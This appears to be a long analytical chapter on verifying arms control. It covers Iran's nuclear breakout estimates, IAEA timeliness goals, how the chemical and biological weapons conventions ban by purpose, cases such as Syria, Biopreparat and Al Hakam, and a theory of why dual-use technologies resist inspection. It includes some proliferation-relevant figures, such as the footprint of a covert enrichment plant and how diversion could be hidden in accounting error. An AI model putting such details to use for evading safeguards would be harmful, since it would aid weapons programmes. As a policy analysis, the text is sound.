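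Secret plants are a more serious omission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, breakout estimates for Iran have generally assumed that it would use its declared plants, where inspectors would almost certainly notice. The same report describes covert plants as the more probable route, so the best-known number in the debate is for the route a careful bomb-maker would be less likely to take. Covert plants can also be small. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's estimate that a plant doing 5,000 SWU a year, almost enough for one significant quantity from natural uranium, would probably fit into 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. It could be much smaller if the operators could divert reactor fuel to use as feed.

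The formula also assumes that everything works. Sagan's review of the historical record shows that bomb programmes have done less well than that. A 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that 18 countries had taken an interest in centrifuge enrichment and seven had produced material with it, after an average of 14 years. Politics can delay a programme, as engineering problems can. In Egypt in the 1960s, Nasser underfunded the nuclear programme partly because its head was an ally of his chief rival.

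Sagan concludes that any general measure of latency is "likely to be a chimera". He is right about countries starting from scratch, whose timetables depend on competence, foreign help and urgency. His conclusion applies less to a state that is already running centrifuges, because it has overcome most of what delays a new programme.

Formulas for breakout time do not include the decision to build a weapon. The Arms Control Association observed in August 2020 that Iran's breakout time had fallen considerably in a year without any sign that its leaders had moved towards building a bomb. It also doubted that Iran would accept the consequences of breaking out for one untested weapon. A state that wanted several weapons would need more material, which would give outsiders longer to notice, although the extra time could be short if it had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%. Albright and colleagues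 thought that Fordow could make enough material for seven weapons in three weeks.

### Why estimates for Iran run from days to a year

In May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Iran would probably need less than a week to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A year later, i24NEWS's *Iran's nuclear timeline remains one year despite US-Israeli air campaign* relayed a Reuters report that American intelligence estimated nine months to a year. The first estimate covers only the material, while the second includes making the weapon, even though i24NEWS also calls it a "breakout" timeline. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that the bombing in between delayed Iran by most of a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020, which the Arms Control Association cites, has the same gap. It estimated six months for the material and two years for a bomb, when Iran's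 programme was smaller.

Estimates of the time needed to produce the material alone have also ranged from days to a year, because Iran's stocks and machines changed. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran could keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67% and enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges. American officials said breakout would then take a year or more, and the formula gives a similar answer. The permitted stock contained about 203 kg of uranium, which represented about 950 SWU of completed work. The centrifuges could do between 4,000 and 5,100 SWU a year, so the remaining 4,400 or so would have taken roughly ten to thirteen months.

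Analysts can reach different estimates from the same inspection report. According to the Arms Control Association, estimates based on the IAEA's June 2020 report ranged from three to six months because the output of Iran's newer centrifuges was uncertain and its stock was a mixture of enrichment levels. Analysts can also confuse two measures of mass. The stock of 60% enriched uranium that Albright and colleagues described in February 2025 contained 274.8 kg of uranium but weighed 406.5 kg including the fluorine combined with it. Using the second figure in a calculation that needed the first would overstate the stock by almost half.

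Sometimes outsiders cannot estimate how long conversion would take. After the attacks of June 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a Washington research group that had published breakout estimates for more than 15 years, stopped giving one because it could no longer identify a route to weapons-grade uranium through Iran's centrifuge plants. Holdren, writing in May 2026, thought Iran might still have hundreds of working machines. If so, Iran could have had a breakout time of weeks, but outsiders could not calculate it without knowing where the machines and the uranium were.

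### Will the warning come in time?

Alongside its conversion-time estimates, which cover only the making of the metal bomb parts, the IAEA has set timeliness goals. These are the longest times that should pass before its inspectors detect a diversion. Cochran quotes the goals for states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear work:

| Starting material | IAEA's estimate of conversion time | Timeliness goal |
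|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | One year |

In every row the goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time. A state that diverted material just after an inspection could therefore finish the metal parts before the next one, even if the IAEA met its goal. Cochran thinks the 7 to 10 days for metal is realistic because he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals require.

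Detection is also only the beginning. Inspectors have to confirm what they found and report it to the IAEA's board, which may refer it to the UN Security Council. Governments then have to agree on what to do, and diplomacy, sanctions or military action take time to work. With deliberation added to the earlier condition for waiting, a regime gives useful warning only if:

conversion time > time to detect + time to deliberate + time to respond

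Suppose detection takes up to 30 days, deliberation 60 and response 90, for a total of 180. If conversion takes a year, governments have six months to spare, and more frequent inspections would make little difference. If conversion takes ten days, even instant detection would leave them 140 days short. More frequent inspections can make up the shortfall only if conversion takes between 150 and 180 days. If it takes 170 days, for example, cutting detection from 30 days to 15 would be enough.

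Cochran concludes from the cases where conversion is quick that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to have enrichment plants, or enough separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb. This follows if the only purpose of inspection is to stop the first bomb. But the IAEA also counts on the risk of early detection to deter states from trying, and a government may fear being caught even if it expects to finish a bomb first. The IAEA calls the strength of this deterrent essentially impossible to quantify.

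An estimate must also specify when conversion starts and ends. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, argues in *Steps to Weaponization* that Iran could prepare the weapon in small, ordinary-looking buildings and move its enriched uranium only about two months before finishing. Moving the uranium would alert the IAEA, but once it was deep underground, outsiders might be unable to intervene without very precise intelligence. On this account, a six-month project could give two months' warning at most, and the chance to act might be over within days. The Arms Control Association agrees that weapon work is easier to hide than enrichment but thinks there would still be time to intervene. Which is right depends largely on whether intelligence agencies could find the workshops.

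Detection can also take indefinitely long. The IAEA stopped verification work in Iran after 28 February 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), so warning of any further step has depended on foreign intelligence. In a plant that separates plutonium, a diversion might never be detected. Cochran calculates that ordinary measurement error at a pilot plant processing 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year could leave 4 to 8 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, and 8 kg is one significant quantity.

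The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lengthened conversion time as well as tightening inspections. Before the talks, Iran would have needed two to three months to make enough material for one bomb at its declared plants. Limits on its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium raised that to about a year. Faster detection alone could not have added nine months of warning, because the whole process would have taken three months at most.

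## How can a treaty ban a purpose but permit the object?

Inspectors can warn of a violation only if a rule defines one. Such a rule is easy to write for a finished nuclear bomb, which has no ordinary use. It is harder to write for poisonous gases and dangerous bacteria, because plastics factories need the gases and vaccine makers need the bacteria. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, both address this with the general-purpose criterion, under which a substance is banned or permitted depending on why its holder keeps it.

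### The wording of the two bans

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, quoted in the UN disarmament office's *Biological Weapons Convention*, forbids members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining microbes or toxins whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A second clause bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. A flask of anthrax bacteria may therefore be lawful if it has a peaceful justification, but a bomb designed to spread the bacteria in war is banned.

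Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. Article II counts every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A chemical is therefore a weapon if its intended purpose is prohibited, or if its type or quantity doesn't fit a permitted purpose.

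The definition of a toxic chemical covers anything whose chemical action on living things can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. That includes chlorine, many pesticides and many medicines. The permitted purposes are also broad. They are industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

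The BWC judges a stock by whether it has a justification and doesn't mention the owner's intention. The CWC does mention intention, but it also restricts the type and quantity of a stock, which an outsider can check. Under both treaties, a government with a suspicious stock has to explain it.

Banning a purpose also stops chemists from escaping the treaty by inventing a new chemical. When an attacker used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the CWC did not list Novichoks, but the attack still broke the treaty. Members added Novichoks to the lists the following year. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* blames the attack on Russia, which denies responsibility.

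### One chemical and several owners

Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas. It is also used to make polyurethane foam and polycarbonate, the tough clear plastic in safety goggles.

The phosgene at a factory making 100,000 tonnes of polycarbonate a year passes the test of type, because the factory has an obvious need for it. Sarin, a nerve agent, would fail. The test of quantity compares the amount of phosgene with what the factory needs. Calculated from molecular weights, each tonne of polycarbonate takes at least 0.39 tonnes of phosgene, so the factory should use about 39,000 tonnes a year. If it made 60,000 tonnes, its owner would have to explain the other 21,000. The owner would also have to explain a warehouse full of phosgene cylinders, because factories usually make the gas on site and use it at once to avoid storing it.

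The third test is purpose. Any phosgene the owner intends for an army's shells is a chemical weapon as soon as the owner decides on that use, even if the accounts are accurate.

Quantity is a weak check on a chemical with such large civilian demand. An accounting error of 1% at this factory could hide about 390 tonnes of phosgene, which is more than a quarter of Syria's entire declared stockpile of chemical agents (a little over 1,300 tons). The check works better for chemicals that industry uses by the kilogram.

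For very small amounts, whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends almost entirely on its purpose. A defence laboratory may keep a little phosgene to test gas masks, but the same amount is a chemical weapon if someone plans to release it in a railway station. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the poison epibatidine had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, an accusation that Russia rejects. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) says that laboratories had made epibatidine since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers, then gave up because it was too toxic. The Director-General told the five governments that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its source. But in such a case the evidence of purpose is the killing itself, so it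 comes too late to prevent the death.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas against rioters but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has confirmed that several samples from the battlefield in Ukraine contained CS, a common tear gas.

### How the chemical treaty makes purpose checkable

No inspectorate could examine every toxic chemical, so the CWC directs its inspectors to the riskiest ones through three lists, called schedules. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) gives the criteria. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses but are not made in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 chemicals have major uses and large markets. The schedules determine what governments must report,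 but whether a chemical is a weapon depends on the general-purpose criterion, so an unlisted chemical can be one. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, yet OPCW investigators have repeatedly found that Syrian forces dropped cylinders of it on towns.

The treaty's annex on verification also sets yearly amounts above which a site must be declared and opened to routine inspection:

| Chemicals | Example | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
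|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g for medical or research laboratories; any amount for protective work | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient and mustard-gas precursor | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration amount |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many solvents and pesticides | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

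A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Governments collect figures from companies and send them on. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, figures for the past year are due within 90 days of the year's end, and plans for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are due at least 60 days before the new year starts.

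The polycarbonate factory is far above both thresholds for phosgene. Its government would get five days' notice of an inspection, which would normally last no more than a day. The inspectors would check that the plant's activities matched its declaration and that nobody was making Schedule 1 chemicals. At Schedule 2 sites they also check that nobody has diverted the listed chemical, but the annex sets no such aim for Schedule 3 sites. So the inspection would probably reveal a hidden nerve-agent line but might miss the diversion of 390 tonnes of phosgene.

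By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, an average of about 170 a year. It planned 200 for 2025, including 130 at plants making unlisted organic chemicals. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so at 200 inspections a year, inspectors would visit the average site about once every 25 years. They visit sites with Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals much more often. For the others, the main safeguard is probably that owners cannot know when inspectors will come.

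### Challenge inspections and the Syrian stockpile

The CWC provides challenge inspections for suspicions that routine visits cannot settle. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. The government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. After the team arrives, the government has up to 108 hours to let it inside the site, and may cover equipment unrelated to the complaint.

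According to the OPCW, which runs exercises to keep its staff ready, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal secret intelligence, and the accused might respond with a challenge of its own. A search that found nothing would also seem to clear a guilty government. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the poison but did not ask it to search Russian laboratories. The possibility of an inspection may still deter some governments, but after 28 years without a request, a government planning to cheat has little reason to expect one.

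The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons that CWC members declared, and the United States finished destroying the last of them in July 2023. Israel has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan have not signed it.

Syria shows the weakness of relying on declarations. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything it had declared. But inspectors could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons. Since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors have been looking for what was left undeclared. In March 2026 the OPCW said that more than 100 places might have been involved in the programme, and that 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's declaration remained open.

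Finding undeclared chemical weapons is hard even when the government cooperates. In January 2026 inspectors arrived at a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. Syrian officials told them the cylinders were gone, and said the next day that the cylinders had left the base in December, reportedly to be destroyed at a scrapyard. The search has since produced results, including the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026, which the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office welcomed in its October statement. As in Iraq before 1991, accurate inspections of what the government had declared revealed little about what it had omitted.

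### The same criterion without inspectors

The BWC has 189 members by UNODA's count, almost as many as the CWC, but no inspectorate, no schedules and no compulsory declarations. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Members have agreed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, but many never send one.

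The criterion is also harder to apply to living things. Bacteria multiply, so a few grams held for research can become a large stock within days, and the amount an owner holds is a poor guide to the amount they could soon have. The CWC requires owners to destroy or convert any plant designed or used since 1946 to make chemical weapons, with exceptions such as very small facilities. The BWC does not ban production plants as such, so a hall of empty fermenters is lawful unless someone can connect it to a banned agent or weapon.

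The Soviet Union exploited these gaps for more than 15 years. It was one of the BWC's three depositaries, the governments that hold the official text. In the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made real vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat also secretly developed weapons from the microbes that cause anthrax, plague and other diseases, with tens of thousands of employees at dozens of sites. Its plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, was kept in reserve for wartime. The plant's former director, Ken Alibek, estimated that it could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a single campaign.

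Outsiders had one strong hint of the Soviet programme in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and the BWC gave nobody the right to inspect the site. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. In January 1991 British and American specialists visited four sites by special arrangement and left convinced that the programme was offensive, partly because they had seen a chamber for testing explosive devices. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992. The visits suggest that inspectors can find evidence even when their hosts are hiding things, but they took place only because Pasechnik had told the visitors where to go.

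Iraq's Al Hakam plant is a better test of the criterion because inspectors could apply it there. Iraq built the plant south-west of Baghdad in 1988 and made anthrax and botulinum toxin in it before the Gulf War. Iraq had signed the BWC but ratified it only in 1991, when the ceasefire terms required it. After the war, Iraq told UN inspectors that Al Hakam made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. By then it did, but the same fermenters could also make weapons agents.

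The inspectors made progress by adding up Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria. Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes in 1988 alone, supposedly for hospitals, which needed less than 200 kg a year. That was enough for nearly two centuries, although the medium keeps for only a few years. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. In August, after the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, it admitted putting them into weapons. The inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

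The quantity test worked there because the amount was far too large for the stated purpose. But the inspectors got their powers from a Security Council resolution imposed on a defeated country. They could demand records, interview staff and return as often as they liked, and they still needed four years.

### The protocol of 2001 and the working group

BWC members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some production plants. It would also have created an inspectorate to make random visits and investigate complaints. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

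The American government argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, and that visits would expose company secrets and biodefence work. The first argument has some merit. Visits would have been short and limited, far weaker than the inspections in Iraq, and an inspector who finds a working vaccine plant cannot prove what it will make next month. But the protocol could help even when a visit found no proof, because investigators could compare a false declaration with import records or a defector's account, as they did with Al Hakam.

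The argument about biodefence also showed how broadly "protective" can be read. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that an American defence agency had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, to learn whether a terrorist could do the same unnoticed. The staff grew only harmless relatives of anthrax, and the government considered the research protective. A foreign inspector who found the plant would have struggled to distinguish it from the pilot stage of a weapons programme.

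In December 2022 members set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the BWC. Its remit includes compliance and verification, according to a US government statement published by EIN Presswire as *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. In December 2024 the group nearly reached consensus on creating bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, neither of which would have carried out inspections. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. The group has until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027, to finish its work. It can only make recommendations, and in late 2026 the BWC still had no inspectorate.

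### A nuclear treaty without a test of quantity

The NPT has no general-purpose criterion. Article II forbids members without nuclear weapons from manufacturing or acquiring them. Article III requires these members to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The purpose test therefore applies to the activity, and no clause requires a country to show that the amount or enrichment level of its uranium fits its needs.

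The difference matters for highly enriched uranium. At the NPT's 2026 Review Conference, the American representative said that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with "no civilian purpose" (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). Under a rule like the CWC's, enriching to those levels could have been a violation in itself unless Iran offered a justification. Under the NPT, a country may enrich to 60% if it declares the material, keeps it under safeguards and is not making a weapon. Standard safeguards agreements also let a country remove material from inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine reactor.

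### Does Article IV include enrichment?

RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, gives the usual case for a right to enrich. Article IV of the NPT protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy without excluding any technology, and enrichment makes reactor fuel, so it is lawful if the purpose is civilian. Practice supports this reading. Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all enrich uranium without nuclear weapons of their own, and NPT members have said in agreed documents that they respect each other's choices about the fuel cycle.

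The United States has long denied that there is a right to enrich. In 2013 its chief negotiator with Iran, Wendy Sherman, told senators that Article IV does not mention enrichment. The right that Article IV grants must also be exercised "in conformity with Articles I and II", so a country that seeks a bomb cannot invoke it. Some critics go further and argue that Article IV cannot protect an activity that inspectors cannot safeguard in time, which is also the worry behind Cochran's proposed ban. The Security Council gave this side a precedent in 2006, when it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment.

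The text favours the first reading as a general rule, because a treaty that grants a right to "production" of nuclear energy and excludes no technology is unlikely to contain an unwritten ban. The second reading is stronger for particular countries, because a right that depends on peaceful purposes can lapse, and the Security Council can override it. However, the treaty does not establish who decides when the right has lapsed.

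The RSIS commentary opposes confining enrichment to the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, arguing that this would deepen an existing inequality and prolong dependence on Russia, which has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity. It proposes instead that the IAEA assess each country's intent to build a weapon, using intelligence and an understanding of the country's politics. But the agency can treat allies and adversaries alike because it leaves intent out. If it graded governments by ideology, it would confirm many members' suspicion that it does not treat countries equally.

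### Are latent states judged by one standard?

The suspicion is that Western governments tolerate in their friends what they punish in Iran. Four countries' records give it some support:

| Country | Plants and materials | Record with inspectors | Response of other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Enriches uranium; has a large reprocessing plant; owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium | No finding of non-compliance | Long-term American consent to reprocessing since 1988 |
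| Brazil | Enriches uranium; is developing a submarine reactor | No finding of non-compliance, but kept parts of its centrifuges out of inspectors' sight in 2004 | Little pressure to stop |
| South Korea | No commercial enrichment or reprocessing | Revealed undeclared laboratory experiments in 2004 | No referral to the Security Council; needs American consent to enrich US-supplied material |
| Iran | Enriched to 60% before the attacks of June 2025 | Concealed centrifuge work for 18 years; IAEA board found non-compliance in 2005 and 2025 | Sanctions and military attacks |

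Japan owns enough plutonium for about 5,500 bombs by the IAEA's measure of 8 kg each, although most of it is in Britain and France. Japan's defenders respond that it has declared the material and lets inspectors into its plants, including under the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives the IAEA wider access. Brazil has refused to sign that protocol, and its navy once ran a secret enrichment programme.

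South Korea's case is the most awkward to compare with Iran's. Its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers, some of it to 77%, and had separated a little plutonium in the 1980s, all without telling the IAEA. The agency's board called this a serious concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance. A year later it made one against Iran. The two cases differed greatly in scale, and South Korea disclosed its experiments itself, while Iran admitted most of its work only after others had exposed it. These differences justify a milder penalty for South Korea but don't explain why the board made no finding, since undeclared enrichment breaches a safeguards agreement at any scale.

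The United States gave Japan permission to enrich and reprocess but withheld it for decades from South Korea, also an ally. The United States agreed only in November 2025 to support a process towards South Korean enrichment and reprocessing, so alliance with Washington does not fully explain which countries get permission either. Iran has been treated as it has mainly because it concealed nuclear activities. But in practice the right to enrich has depended on trust and bargaining power as well as law, and countries without enrichment plants object to this.

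### The Review Conference of 2026

NPT members review the treaty every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They failed to do so at the conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026, as they had in 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that an important obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on language about Iran, which Iran refused. Iran also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants.

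The sentence would have added little to Iran's obligations, because Article II already forbids it to make or acquire nuclear weapons. It mattered because it named one country. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the document to the members. The United States then proposed adopting only the passages on improving future reviews, but Russia and China objected. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says that Iran also helped block this proposal, and that another dispute might have caused the conference to fail even without the one over Iran.

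Access to enrichment was also in dispute, and Russia sided with Iran, according to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York*. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* traces the failure to a deeper problem, which is that governments increasingly treat disarmament, safeguards and peaceful use as separate matters, although the treaty joined them in one bargain. The nuclear-weapon states gave some grounds for the complaint. Flatoff and Kimball describe all five working together to remove the draft's specific commitments to reduce their arsenals.

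The review conference's failure did not change the treaty's legal obligations. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, November 2026) found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Their next review conference is in 2031.

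## When can inspectors tell the two uses apart?

The chemical and biological weapons treaties both define what they ban by its purpose, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe argue that such differences come partly from the technology. A government that agrees to limit a weapon has to detect cheating by the other side while keeping its own secrets from the other side's inspectors. Dual-use technologies differ in how hard they make each task.

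### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use of a technology from the civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- Physical form: a battleship has heavy guns and armour that a freighter lacks, but a microbe grown for a weapon can be identical to one grown for a vaccine.
- Development path: if the military version needs its own designs and production methods, building it leaves a trail.
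- Deployment pattern: a missile in an underground silo looks nothing like a space rocket on a civilian launch pad.
- Conversion speed: slow conversion gives outsiders longer to notice.

An agreement needs more monitoring when the two uses are harder to tell apart. The damage this monitoring does depends on integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge integration by the technology's range of uses and by the cost of each extra unit, since cheap technologies spread more widely.

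Inspecting a highly integrated technology exposes things the agreement doesn't cover. A visit to a drone factory to look for armed drones might also reveal weak points in other military drones, trade secrets about commercial ones, and which factories to bomb in a war. Nuclear plants mostly stand apart from other military and industrial activity, so inspecting one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they didn't mention a wider military risk.

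Combining the two properties gives four cells:

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects, because an agreement needs little monitoring and exposes little. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects, because an agreement needs intrusive inspections but governments can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Modest prospects, because inspections would expose a lot but governments can often manage without them. Examples: aircraft, naval vessels | "Dead zone", because an agreement needs intrusive inspections that governments won't accept. Examples: drones, cyber weapons, space systems |

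The Washington naval treaty of 1922 belongs in the lower left cell. It had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because battleships took years to build and were built in the open. When governments did need to inspect widely used weapons, they restricted the inspections. For example, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could look at tanks and aircraft.

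### How much openness is too much?

The table reflects a trade-off between transparency and security, which Coe and Vaynman (2019) model as a bargaining problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. One state could arm in secret, and another offers it concessions for not doing so. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, but it can't reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions.

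If one ignores the discount that states apply to future gains, the condition for making cheating unprofitable is:

(s + d × (1 − s)) × reward ≥ s × gain from arming − cost of trying

Here s is the chance that a secret effort succeeds before the next check, and d is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. In the model, finished weapons become known at once, so the cheater loses the reward in either case.

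Suppose that s is 20%, the new weapons are worth 100, trying costs 8 and the reward is worth 20. Cheating has an expected gain of 12, so the chance of losing the reward must be at least 60%, which requires d to be at least 50%.

Suppose also that spies and satellites detect 20% of efforts without any inspections. Attacking would leave the monitoring state 15 worse off than keeping the deal, but each further ten percentage points of detection reveals military secrets worth 3 to it. Inspections are then safe until detection reaches 70%, and any level between 50% and 70% supports a deal. Changing one number at a time gives different results:

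| Case | Detection needed | Highest safe detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 50% | 70% | Deal with inspections |
| Each ten points reveals secrets worth 6 | 50% | 45% | No deal |
| Chance of secret success rises to 25% | 80% | 70% | No deal |
| Spies and satellites alone detect 50% | 50% | No inspections needed | Deal without inspections |

In this model, if inspections revealed nothing useful except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could grant more access until detection was good enough. This assumes that enough access would always expose a violation, which is plausible for battleships but doubtful for a few grams of bacteria.

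Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off to explain Iraq's conduct before 2003. Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites run by the security service that both hid his weapons programmes and protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The Iraq Survey Group thought that Saddam wanted to keep Iran unsure about his weapons, but relying on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman find no evidence for that. Their explanation fits the pattern of obstruction well, but it is harder to accept their claim that Iraq would have avoided the war by opening up completely, because inspectors returned in November 2002 with wide access and the invasion still went ahead.

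Negotiators can sometimes reduce what an inspection exposes. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept such inspections at its own sites. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. It showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Inspectors learned less, but still enough to support the treaty.

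### Missiles, satellites and the Space Shuttle

Long-range missiles became easier to control in the 1970s, while satellites became harder. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so American negotiators wanted to inspect both, but the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit missiles.

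Vaynman and Volpe attribute this success mainly to the change in the rockets, whereas an earlier study that Vaynman wrote with Coe credited better reconnaissance satellites. The Americans had already identified the main Soviet space facilities from above by 1962, which suggests that seeing the sites wasn't enough. But they still had to see the sites to tell a silo from a launch pad, so the satellites probably mattered as well.

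In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American officials were confident they could spot a bomb in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. During the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Armies came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies used them for shipping and surveying.

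The United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which was still in development. The Americans refused to restrict what they considered a civilian vehicle, but struggled to find a way to prove it wasn't a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because systems built for other purposes could attack satellites. It added that disclosing information through inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

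The satellite talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same governments had signed a treaty on missiles that June, so worsening relations don't explain the failure well. In 1987 they also accepted intrusive inspections of intermediate-range missiles while making no progress on satellites. This contrast is some of the best evidence for the theory, because the two governments and their quarrels were the same in both sets of talks. The 1984 report is weaker evidence. The Reagan administration wanted to develop an anti-satellite weapon and space-based missile defences, which gave it good reason to call a ban unverifiable.

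### The test on 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on every technology they counted as a distinct weapon or weapon platform that states have used in the modern era. They left out components such as microprocessors, technologies that only improve other weapons, support functions such as communications, and means of production. To check that they had missed nothing, they went through the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010.

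Vaynman and Volpe then wrote case studies and used a codebook to rate each technology as high or low on distinguishability, and separately on military and civilian integration. When a technology's attributes conflicted, they decided which mattered more. Ratings for five of the 24 technologies changed over time, which makes 29 episodes. They counted 23 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it.

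| Cell | Episodes | With an agreement | Unclear or awkward cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | 2 | 2 | None |
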